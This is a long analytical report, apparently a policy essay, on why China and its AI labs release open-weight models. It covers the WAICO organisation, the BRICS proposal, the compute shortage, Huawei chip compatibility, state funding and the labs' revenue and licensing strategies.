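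The 5,000 places run until 2031, so nobody can yet say whether China will keep that promise.

### WAICO: members, seat and powers

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said at the time that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China.

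The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its seat in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Creating the organisation outside the UN system is a change of course for Beijing. Less than three years earlier, in the 2023 initiative, it had supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on founding an international institution to govern AI.

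The founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. The Chinese ministry names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Their signatures bring the total to at least 34.

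Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, so many governments came to Shanghai without signing up to WAICO. Schaefer regards WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of steering the Global South towards Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at running technology organisations, which mostly did poorly, but wants to see a wider range of signatories before she believes in it. Five more members joined two weeks later, but none is a large AI market or a close ally of Washington.

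WAICO's powers look limited. The RCC lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that different countries' systems work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. It can draft, coordinate and recommend, but nothing on that list lets it supply a model, license one or cut a member off. The standards work may matter most, because companies in member countries would have a reason to build to the specifications WAICO agrees on. Chinese companies would presumably have a large part in writing them.

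The NDRC's plan never names WAICO, according to Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), which still calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If that reading is right, one of the first intergovernmental organisations for AI will work from an agenda written by a Chinese ministry.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier. They argue that the bank offered developing countries loans, while WAICO mainly offers access to models, which its members already have. The comparison fits the timing, since Beijing set up both institutions before Washington had an alternative. It fits what they offer less well, because a bank chooses its borrowers and can refuse them further loans, whereas WAICO doesn't control downloads from Hugging Face, where outsiders get the same files as members.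 Unless China reserves some models for members, joining gives a country only meetings, training and a say on standards.

### The BRICS proposal

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi also proposed an open-source AI community for the group, with cooperation on large language models, applications and technical training, according to *China's AI push to the Global South* (CKGSB Knowledge, 2026), from a business school in Beijing. This offer concerns the models more directly than anything he promised in Shanghai.

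BRICS works by consensus, so Xi needs India's consent as much as Russia's to create such a community. That makes the forum awkward for Beijing, because India, the summit's host, is not among the nine WAICO founders named by the Chinese ministry and the RCC. Russia and Indonesia, both BRICS members, are on that list, and Iran signed at the end of July. The forum is also useful, because a BRICS community would bring China and India into the same project even if India never joins WAICO. So would two of the six application centres, because India belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

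A Chinese think-tank report from July, *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, by Jiang (2026) and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives some idea of what the BRICS countries might want from cooperating on AI. It lists three motives: developing industry, escaping rich countries' technological restrictions and monopoly on rules, and meeting "discourse" needs, which means strengthening and expanding the group's influence in the world. Officials constantly talk about the first two in their speeches but hardly ever mention influence.

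### What Chinese scholars write more openly

The law professor Zhang Huibin wrote of "using technology to carry rules" in a June 2026 article with Xu Lei in a Chinese university journal. According to Cheung and Wang, who quote the article, Zhang and Xu treat open models as a digital public good and consider carrying rules through technology "more sustainable and more persuasive" than exporting the rules alone.

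The abstract of *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes the release of weights as a strategic choice to spread a technological ecosystem, defend China's security and sovereignty, and compete over legal rules. The stated aim is to offset limits on computing power through "intellectual spillover" and speed up the adaptation of Chinese chips to the models. The abstract attributes this strategy to "Chinese large models", but models cannot have a strategy. Laboratories chose to publish for their own reasons, and Zhang and Xu describe the combined result as if one strategist had planned it.

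In the same abstract, they also complain that open weights depart from the traditional spirit of open source in both legal nature and licence terms, so the name no longer fits.

Another Chinese author, Liu, took the argument about standards further in an article translated in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit*. Liu thinks great-power status in AI will depend on whose technology the world adopts. His or her model is the internet: in Liu's account, Washington used central policy, open source, compulsory standards and the export of trained people in the 1980s to make an American protocol, TCP/IP, the world's standard for moving data. Liu believes China could attempt the same with AI, and that American tariffs and export controls have given it an opening.

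TCP/IP is a good example, but it also shows the limits of the idea. It helped American companies, which understood it early and built on it, but it never gave Washington a way to stop another country from using it. If Chinese models became a standard of that kind, Beijing could expect prestige, business and a strong voice in technical committees, but it would need something more to control users.

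Such articles are limited evidence of government policy. Professors at Chinese state universities write to advise officials, but also to win grants, build careers and justify what is already happening. Cheung and Wang caution that neither the legislature nor the State Council had asked for a draft AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, and that its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". A striking phrase in a law journal is even further from being policy than that complete draft law.

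Chinese editors are unlikely to print open praise of an aim that the leadership has rejected, so Zhang and Xu's articles show that the idea is respectable and available to officials. Finding the same idea in an official's instructions would be stronger evidence.

The claim that the models will bring the rules with them comes from Zhang and Xu, though parts of it appear in official texts. The State Council, Xi and the NDRC all call for coordination on technical standards and encourage open source, and standards are among WAICO's main functions. But the official texts treat standards and open source separately, as different items in the Opinions, different points in Xi's speech and different initiatives in the action plan. The State Council and Xi also refer to alignment, which could in principle be mutual, rather than to other countries accepting Chinese norms.

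The phrase about dependence is even less well sourced. The House committees quote "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" in their foreword but name neither the researchers nor their academy. "Stickiness" is an ordinary marketing term for customers' tendency to stay with a product. The committees' sentence goes on to say that the purpose is "to create lasting dependence on PRC technology", but it doesn't present those words as a quotation. They may be a fair summary of what the researchers meant, or the committees' own conclusion.

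The published record establishes that Beijing officially wants Chinese open-source projects to have international influence, China to help shape AI standards, and developing countries to see China as the country that helped them. Official silence about dependence doesn't prove that Beijing isn't seeking it, because no government would tell customers that it hoped to make them dependent, and the State Council knew that foreigners would read the Opinions.

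## What does China gain at home from giving models away?

Open models would be useful to China even if no foreigner downloaded one, mainly because China is short of computing power and publishing a model lets other people's computers do part of the computing.

### How short of computing power is China?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States. According to Cheung and Wang, he thought this put China two years behind. The figure became public when minutes of the meeting leaked.

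Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so outsiders have to estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers could draw. They then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened.

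Horinger has an estimated computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

This is similar to Liang's 5%, but it compares only two sites, and a country with many medium-sized data centres could have a much larger total share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, puts about 75% of known performance in the United States and 15% in China. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 while the main Chinese cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although Bank of America estimated $98 billion for China.

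The gap in new chips is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by renting computers abroad. ServerNews, a Russian site citing the South China Morning Post, puts the capacity they rent at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's expected output. Washington moved to cut off this access in November, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

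Liang's 5% is towards the low end of these comparisons, and counting machines rented abroad would give a higher figure than counting only those in China. The shortage is severe by any of these measures.

### Who pays to run and improve a published model?

A lab needs chips to train a model and then to run it for users. The final training run costs the same however popular the model becomes, but running the model costs more with every customer. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it warned that it could handle only limited traffic until Huawei's newest systems shipped in quantity later in the year, as Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Because the weights were public, customers could use another hosting provider or run V4 themselves. DeepSeek didn't have to buy the chips they used, which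 outside China could include Nvidia chips that American law stops DeepSeek from buying.

Outsiders also do some of the work of improving the models, by building derivatives and writing code that makes the models run faster. Luong points out that labs can build on each other's work without repeating pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek, for example, turned one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a reasoning model that it says outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos, and at the end of 2025 the adapted model was the most downloaded in its size class on Hugging Face.

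Giving models away eases China's chip shortage, but only partly, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and others still train large models of their own.

A lab that releases a model's weights can study whatever outsiders publish, including derivatives, code, bug reports and research papers. It also gains a reputation, which helps it recruit. It doesn't get users' conversations, which would show where the model fails. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the lab also isn't paid when a company runs the weights on its own machines. Foreign competitors can read the same published work, so they get some of the benefit too.

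DeepSeek may also need less help serving customers than it did in April. Huawei allocated it about 16,000 new chips, according to the leaked minutes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if the smaller V4 Flash handled most of the work, and that paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion. His demand figure leaves out the free chatbot, and it would presumably be higher if people could get DeepSeek's models only from DeepSeek. Still, a shortage of chips for serving customers explains the company's releases less well now than it did in the spring.

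### What do published models do for Chinese chips?

Nvidia's advantage lies partly in CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI models on its chips. Small programs called kernels do the heavy arithmetic, and developers have spent years writing and correcting them for CUDA. A company that moves a model to Huawei's Ascend chips has to replace those kernels and check that the model still works. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, came out in 2018 and is far less mature.

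Published weights make it easier for a chipmaker to catch up. Its engineers can load a popular model, see which operations run slowly and rewrite the kernels for those operations. They also know the work will matter to customers, because so many people already use the model. With a closed model, they would first need the developer to share the weights.

A lab can also design its models for Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model's number format suited the next generation of domestic hardware. The format, UE8M0 FP8, uses 8 bits per number where many models use 16, which would halve the memory needed for a model the size of V4 Pro (1.6 trillion weights) from 3.2 terabytes to 1.6. The format also restricts certain scaling factors to powers of two, which simplifies the arithmetic.

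Huawei's main AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, couldn't process this 8-bit number format directly, but the 2026 successor, the 950 series, can. Chips take years to design, so DeepSeek was probably following Huawei's plans rather than setting them.

#### Ready on the first day

Before DeepSeek-V4, usually only Nvidia's chips could run a major new model on the day it came out, according to TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese research firm. *Eight Chinese AI Chips Achieve Day‑Zero DeepSeek‑V4 Compatibility*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, lists chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Iluvatar, Baidu's Kunlun and Alibaba's T-Head that could run V4 on its release day.

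TrendForce names only the first four. The newsletter China AI Dispatch helps explain the difference. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, used its FlagOS software to get V4 Flash running on chips from seven Chinese makers as well as Nvidia, and Cambricon announced support separately. So not all eight Chinese makers did the work on their own, and the work was to run a finished model, which is easier than training one.

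Publication can't fully explain this readiness, either. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that DeepSeek had let Chinese chipmakers test V4 before its release but had not given American ones the same access. A lab with closed models could do that too. Publication also lets any chipmaker, university or customer keep improving how the model runs after its release.

The week before the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a DeepSeek model appearing on Huawei chips first would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States, Fortune reported.

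#### From a demonstration to everyday service

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial public traffic for V4.1 Flash, and it published the code it uses to run the model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first word of an answer, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had earlier found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

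Much of this speed comes from caching, in which the system reuses its earlier work on text it has already seen. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports 929,600 input tokens a second per chip including cached text, but only 26,030 without it, because DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input. A service whose users sent new documents each time would need many more chips. Even so, Huawei's hardware now runs a popular commercial model for customers.

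DeepSeek's code may help Huawei more than the weights do, because it saves other companies much of the work of moving from CUDA. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get enough of elsewhere, and DeepSeek's demanding work shows Huawei what to fix. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The new code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so American companies can use it.

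#### What still ties labs to Nvidia?

Training is the main obstacle. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's. Cunningham considers this reasonable for running models but thinks training takes eight to ten.

Large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, however. The delivery company Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible. LongCat performs well below the best models.

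Epoch AI thinks that Chinese labs and Huawei could eventually improve each other's products, as American labs and Nvidia have done, but calls this "still nascent". Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could obtain some "noncompliant chips" and that it bought Huawei's mainly to support the domestic industry.

Better software won't solve Huawei's supply problem, because the company doesn't have enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand inside China already exceeds what Huawei can make, and that the company has put off selling the chips abroad.

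### The two-loops argument

Luong's March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that open models strengthen China through two feedback loops. In the software loop, labs publish models, developers adapt them, and the results help labs make better models, which attract more developers. In the factory loop, cheap models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data about physical work. Companies use that data to improve the models, which lets them automate more.

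Small models connect the loops, because a factory that wants to detect faulty parts can train a small open model on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware. It doesn't need a model as large as Kimi K3. Luong argues that American export controls do little to slow this kind of adoption, because they target the chips needed for the largest training runs.

Her evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

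| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese labs publish more models | Measured: 32 open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, in Epoch AI's data |
| Developers adopt and adapt them | Measured: downloads, and over 100,000 Qwen derivatives |
| Labs build on each other's models | Examples, such as the DeepSeek and ByteDance versions of Qwen |
| This makes the original models improve faster | Inferred |
| Factories and robot makers use open models | Examples, such as a Shanghai laboratory's robot-control model built on Qwen |
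| Their data go back into better models | Inferred |
| The two loops speed each other up | Inferred |

The case for the factory loop has the larger gap. Luong's main industrial example is a plant in Guangdong where AI inspection of camera images cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. She doesn't say that the plant used an open model or that its images reached a model developer. A manufacturer could easily treat such images as a trade secret.

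Luong also records obstacles inside China. Data security law limits what companies may share, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's best data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has responded with a national data registry and with accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset. These measures encourage firms to collect and trade data but don't show that the data are improving models.

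Chinese industry could still benefit greatly without a second loop. If a small open model reduces waste in thousands of factories, China gains even if no developer sees the data. This claim is simpler than Luong's, and the evidence supports it better. But these gains wouldn't give China the lasting and growing lead over the United States she envisions.

### Can the state run the models offline?

A ministry that relies on a foreign company's API risks exposing its documents and losing access to the model. A Chinese company's closed API would keep the data in China, but the ministry would still depend on the supplier. Cheung and Wang argue that government bodies, banks and the military can run a model without any outside connection and train it on classified material only if they have the weights.

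The argument is sound as far as the technology goes, but it concerns having a model, which doesn't require publishing it. Alibaba could give the defence ministry a private copy of a closed model. Publication adds convenience, because a county government or small bank can download the model for free, compare it with others and hire any contractor to install it.

Publishing a model also makes it available to foreign armed forces. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that this matters little for now, because few organisations have enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China. The United States does, but it already has stronger models.

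There is less evidence about actual use. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek to their internal systems after R1 came out in 2025, but considers much of this a fad. Cheung and Wang explain why the military and banks would want offline models, but they don't name any military body or bank that runs one.

### Would these gains be enough?

Even if Beijing had no interest in influence abroad, it would want Chinese firms to share the results of expensive training, chipmakers to have popular models to work on, and factories and public offices to get cheap AI. Beijing could get much of this without publication by having labs give chipmakers early access, sell private copies to ministries and offer factories low prices. But that would take a separate agreement for every user, and officials would have to choose who received what. Publishing the models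 avoids both problems by making them available to everyone at once.

A model published for all of China also reaches foreigners, because there is no practical way to keep the file out of other countries. A government concerned only with its own economy could therefore end up supplying models to Kenya or Brazil without intending to.

The domestic gains are enough to explain why Beijing allows and encourages open release, but not why it founded WAICO, promised 5,000 training places to developing countries or asked for "internationally influential" open-source projects. These efforts take money and attention and do little for Chinese factories or chips, so a foreign-policy aim is a much more likely reason for them.

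It is harder to say how much of the openness is due to the chip shortage. Luong has dismissed the shortage as an explanation, but in her March paper she calls it "an open question" whether the openness reflects strategy or necessity. The obvious test is whether Chinese labs keep releasing open models once they have plenty of chips. That may take years, since Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

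## Do the labs act for the state or for themselves?

The gains to China explain why officials tolerate open release, but the labs decide to release the weights, and they give up revenue by doing so. Their executives describe open release as a way to find customers. State bodies own parts of some labs and buy from them, but that is different from telling them what to publish.

### The labs' own reasons

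Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had changed the leadership's thinking. He said R1 showed that a company could become "really famous" by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. He said a company needs to "expand the cake first" and then take a bite.

His other reason was trust. Li said a Chinese company that offers only an API can't get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An American firm that won't send its documents to Z.ai's servers may still run Z.ai's model on its own servers. Cheung and Wang, who quote the interview, conclude that Chinese firms have reasons to publish their models even without a push from Beijing.

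An executive speaking to Americans has an obvious interest in making his company sound like any other business. Still, Li makes the unflattering admission that foreigners distrust Z.ai, and his account helps explain why the company changed course after R1. Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, gives a similar reason in Li Mingming's (李) *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (2026). He says Chinese labs have no worldwide cloud business to sell through, so they use free models to enter foreign markets.

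ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, and it has less need for free publicity. About 380 million people use the Doubao app each month, and ByteDance's cloud arm handled 49.5% of the tokens that large language models processed on China's public clouds in 2025. Its models also bring in advertising, because producers use its Seedance video model to make short dramas cheaply, then pay to promote them on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app.

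Alibaba has acted both for the state and for itself. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports from January 2026 that its technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, from the newsletter aiproem, gives a similar account of Lin Junyang, who led Qwen. Lin believed in open source and left after clashing with the chief executive, Eddie Wu, who wanted to make money from AI.

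Both accounts are second-hand, and outsiders can't tell how far the argument over openness caused either departure. But in both accounts, the argument was about business. Alibaba's managers would have had little to argue over if Beijing had ordered the company to publish its models.

### Who owns and funds the labs?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China point to state investment and subsidised computing, and write that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The evidence for state financial support is much better than the evidence for state control.

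State-owned funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), as summarised in Bianews' (鞭牛士) *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). In chips and servers, investors with state backing supplied 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Beijing is putting its money mainly into the chips that China lacks, and if 25% is the average for the whole industry, the share in everything else, including models, must be lower.

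The ties differ a good deal from one lab to the next.

**Z.ai** has the most documented connections to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a state university. Reuters reported in March 2025 that a Hangzhou city investment fund had joined a financing round of more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). The same year, Z.ai worked with Hangzhou's city investment group on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance. Its other customers include government agencies, state companies and banks. The House committees devote an annex to Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. But Z.ai has raised over 30 billion yuan by selling shares in Hong Kong, so it has many other investors to satisfy.

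DeepSeek began with private money from High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market at a reported valuation of $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Its adviser, CITIC Securities, belongs to a state-owned group, but arranging the share sale does not by itself give CITIC control over what DeepSeek releases.

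Moonshot, in which Alibaba bought a large stake in 2024, was worth about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion by August 2026. MiniMax is listed in Hong Kong and earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. Alibaba is also a listed company, and its managers answer to shareholders around the world.

ByteDance is the clearest reason not to treat a state ownership stake as control over model releases. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed firm had taken 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director could tell the government a great deal about the company and object to decisions. Yet ByteDance is the large developer that has kept its main models closed, even while the State Council was praising open source.

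Evidence that the state directs releases might include an instruction from a ministry, a grant that a lab loses if it doesn't publish its models, or a board decision that cites a government request. The State Council's 2025 Opinions contain no order to publish models.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. This matters most where a lab holds something an agency might want, such as its API users' conversations, and less for a model running on an American server. The law is part of why foreigners "don't accept" Chinese labs' APIs, which gives the labs a commercial reason to publish their weights. Because of the secrecy requirement, a lab could also be helping the government without its shareholders or customers ever hearing about it.

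### Who earns the money from an open model?

The Epoch AI study *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, 6 October 2026) examines the income of six firms: ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Together they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Zhang Yaqi (张), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives estimates of each company's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve): about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are $65 billion and $40 billion. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out much of what AI does for the companies' other businesses. DeepSeek's figure is also uncertain, as Rhodium's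 September estimate was only half as large.

This gap is partly due to low prices and partly to competition from hosting providers. DeepSeek, the extreme case, receives about $8 of every $100 that customers spend on its models through OpenRouter. Hosting providers receive the rest. They usually pay the original lab no licence fee, according to a Rhodium finding cited in Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

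Hosting providers spend some of the other $92 on chips and electricity that DeepSeek would otherwise have had to buy, so not all of it is lost profit. DeepSeek presumably keeps far more of what people spend in China, where many customers go to it directly.

#### Twenty days of GLM-5.3 Flash

The study shows how quickly a lab can lose its customers. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. Developers already liked the model because they had tried it when it was available anonymously as Ox Alpha. Fortune reported that Z.ai had announced a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

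Other companies were selling the model within hours. Twelve were selling it after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Over those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model rose by 17%.

Daily traffic to GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter grew 17% over 20 days, while Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. The traffic Z.ai handled therefore fell by about 70%, which matches Epoch AI's own figure, and the other sellers' traffic grew to more than seven times its starting level.

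This was a small, cheap model on a site full of price-conscious developers, so other models may differ. But Z.ai's older models show a similar split. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* reports that outside hosting providers handled about 75% of GLM-5 traffic on OpenRouter in the 24 hours before 16 September.

#### What is left after serving the customer

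Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of a service, here mostly the cost of running the model. It does not subtract research and training costs. The figures below come from Epoch AI's estimates or company accounts.

| Business | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 through its own API | 2026 | 85% |
| DeepSeek, V4 models through its own API | 2026 | 70–80% |
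| MiniMax, API and business services | January–September 2025 | 69.4% |
| Z.ai, custom installations | 2025 | 48.8% |
| Z.ai, API | 2025 | 18.9% |
| Z.ai, API | January–June 2026 | 24.6% |
| MiniMax, consumer apps | January–September 2025 | 4.7% |

InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site that translates the foreign press, mistranslated "gross margin" as "growth in gross profit" in its version of a South China Morning Post article on the study. Its readers would think that Z.ai's gross profit from its API had risen by 24.6%, when 24.6% was the share of API revenue left after direct costs.

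DeepSeek's high margin shows that an open developer can make good money on the requests it serves if its models are cheap enough to run. But it loses sales to other providers, which handle most requests for its models on OpenRouter. Z.ai has also lost sales, and its margin on the rest is much lower. Rhodium estimates company-wide gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic and 45% for DeepSeek, both well below their API margins, and about 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax.

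MiniMax also spent two and a half times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, or about 14 times its gross profit.

### How the labs try to get paid

Moonshot has gone furthest in trying to charge the hosting providers. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had very light terms. Moonshot AI (2025) adapted it from a standard permissive licence and required any company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

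The licence for Kimi K3, published with the weights in July 2026, requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the clause. It applies to any company that sells access to models and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 consecutive months. All revenue counts towards the limit, not just revenue from K3, so every big cloud company exceeds it. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff does not need an agreement.

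Moonshot then sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from services based on K3, Reuters reported in August. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement, and the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Neither company has published its percentage.

A 30% share would be a good deal for Moonshot. If a cloud company sold $1 million of K3 services, Moonshot would get $300,000 without needing any chips to serve those customers. At its current margin, Z.ai keeps $246,000 from $1 million of its own API sales and has to obtain the chips to serve its customers.

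The clause may also limit price competition. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens. None undercut K3 the way providers undercut GLM-5.3 Flash a month later. But K3 is also far more expensive to run, which may have mattered more than the licence.

Z.ai has since signed its own agreements. In October, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, and will reportedly share the revenue with Z.ai. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to the company but not what they may buy from it. Z.ai has signed similar agreements with several other cloud companies, again without disclosing the terms.

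Moonshot may have trouble enforcing its licence. American copyright law generally protects only what a human has created, and an automated process produces a model's weights, so a court might decide that nobody owns them. Moonshot would also have to find out who is selling K3, perhaps under another name, and how much they earn. Signed contracts avoid some of these problems, but the newsletter Interconnected points out that they expose Moonshot to American law far more than a free download did, which would make it easier for Washington to restrict the business.

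Alibaba can also profit by selling cloud computing, since a company that starts with a free Qwen model may well rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with growth accelerating to 45%. Eddie Wu credits the open-model ecosystem with creating demand, but how much of that revenue comes from users of open models isn't public. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable business.

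### Does weak revenue point to the state?

Chinese models are heavily used but earn little revenue, and the labs raise new funding every year. This is roughly what we would expect if Beijing wanted the models used everywhere and was willing to cover the losses, but also if private investors expected large profits later. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. DeepSeek's share price values it at 163 times its annual revenue, against 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Some of this money comes from state funds, but investors who pay such prices are normally betting on growth.

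Losing money on a popular product is weak evidence that a lab acts for the state. American companies do it too, and few people would infer that Washington is behind them. About 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in 2025, and OpenAI was spending $3.9 billion a year to serve the rest.

The labs' recent behaviour looks commercial. Z.ai raised its API prices three times in 2026, MiniMax doubled its prices, and Moonshot charges more than three times as much for K3 as for its predecessor. These increases and K3's licence would do little to spread Chinese models as widely as possible. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that other Chinese labs cut prices by up to 99%, but companies with different costs and customers can be expected to set different prices.

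The House committees see the new licences as the second stage of a plan in which China first makes the world dependent and then charges it. The labs have started charging, but K3's clause applies regardless of country, and one of the first companies known to have agreed to share revenue is Chinese.

State money can still affect what the labs publish without anyone giving an order. In 2025, custom installations for customers such as government agencies, state companies and banks brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue and, given the margins above, nearly nine tenths of its gross profit. That profit helped support a company that was giving its models away, whether or not the customers cared about open source. By the first half of 2026, these installations were down to 13.5% of revenue. Z.ai had scaled them back because each project was so expensive to deliver, and its API sales had grown very quickly.

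The evidence suggests that the business model is unfinished rather than a failure. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and was about ten times that by September. Li Mingming cites a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, with Kimi alone at 61%. However, much of that money may go to American hosting providers rather than to the Chinese labs.

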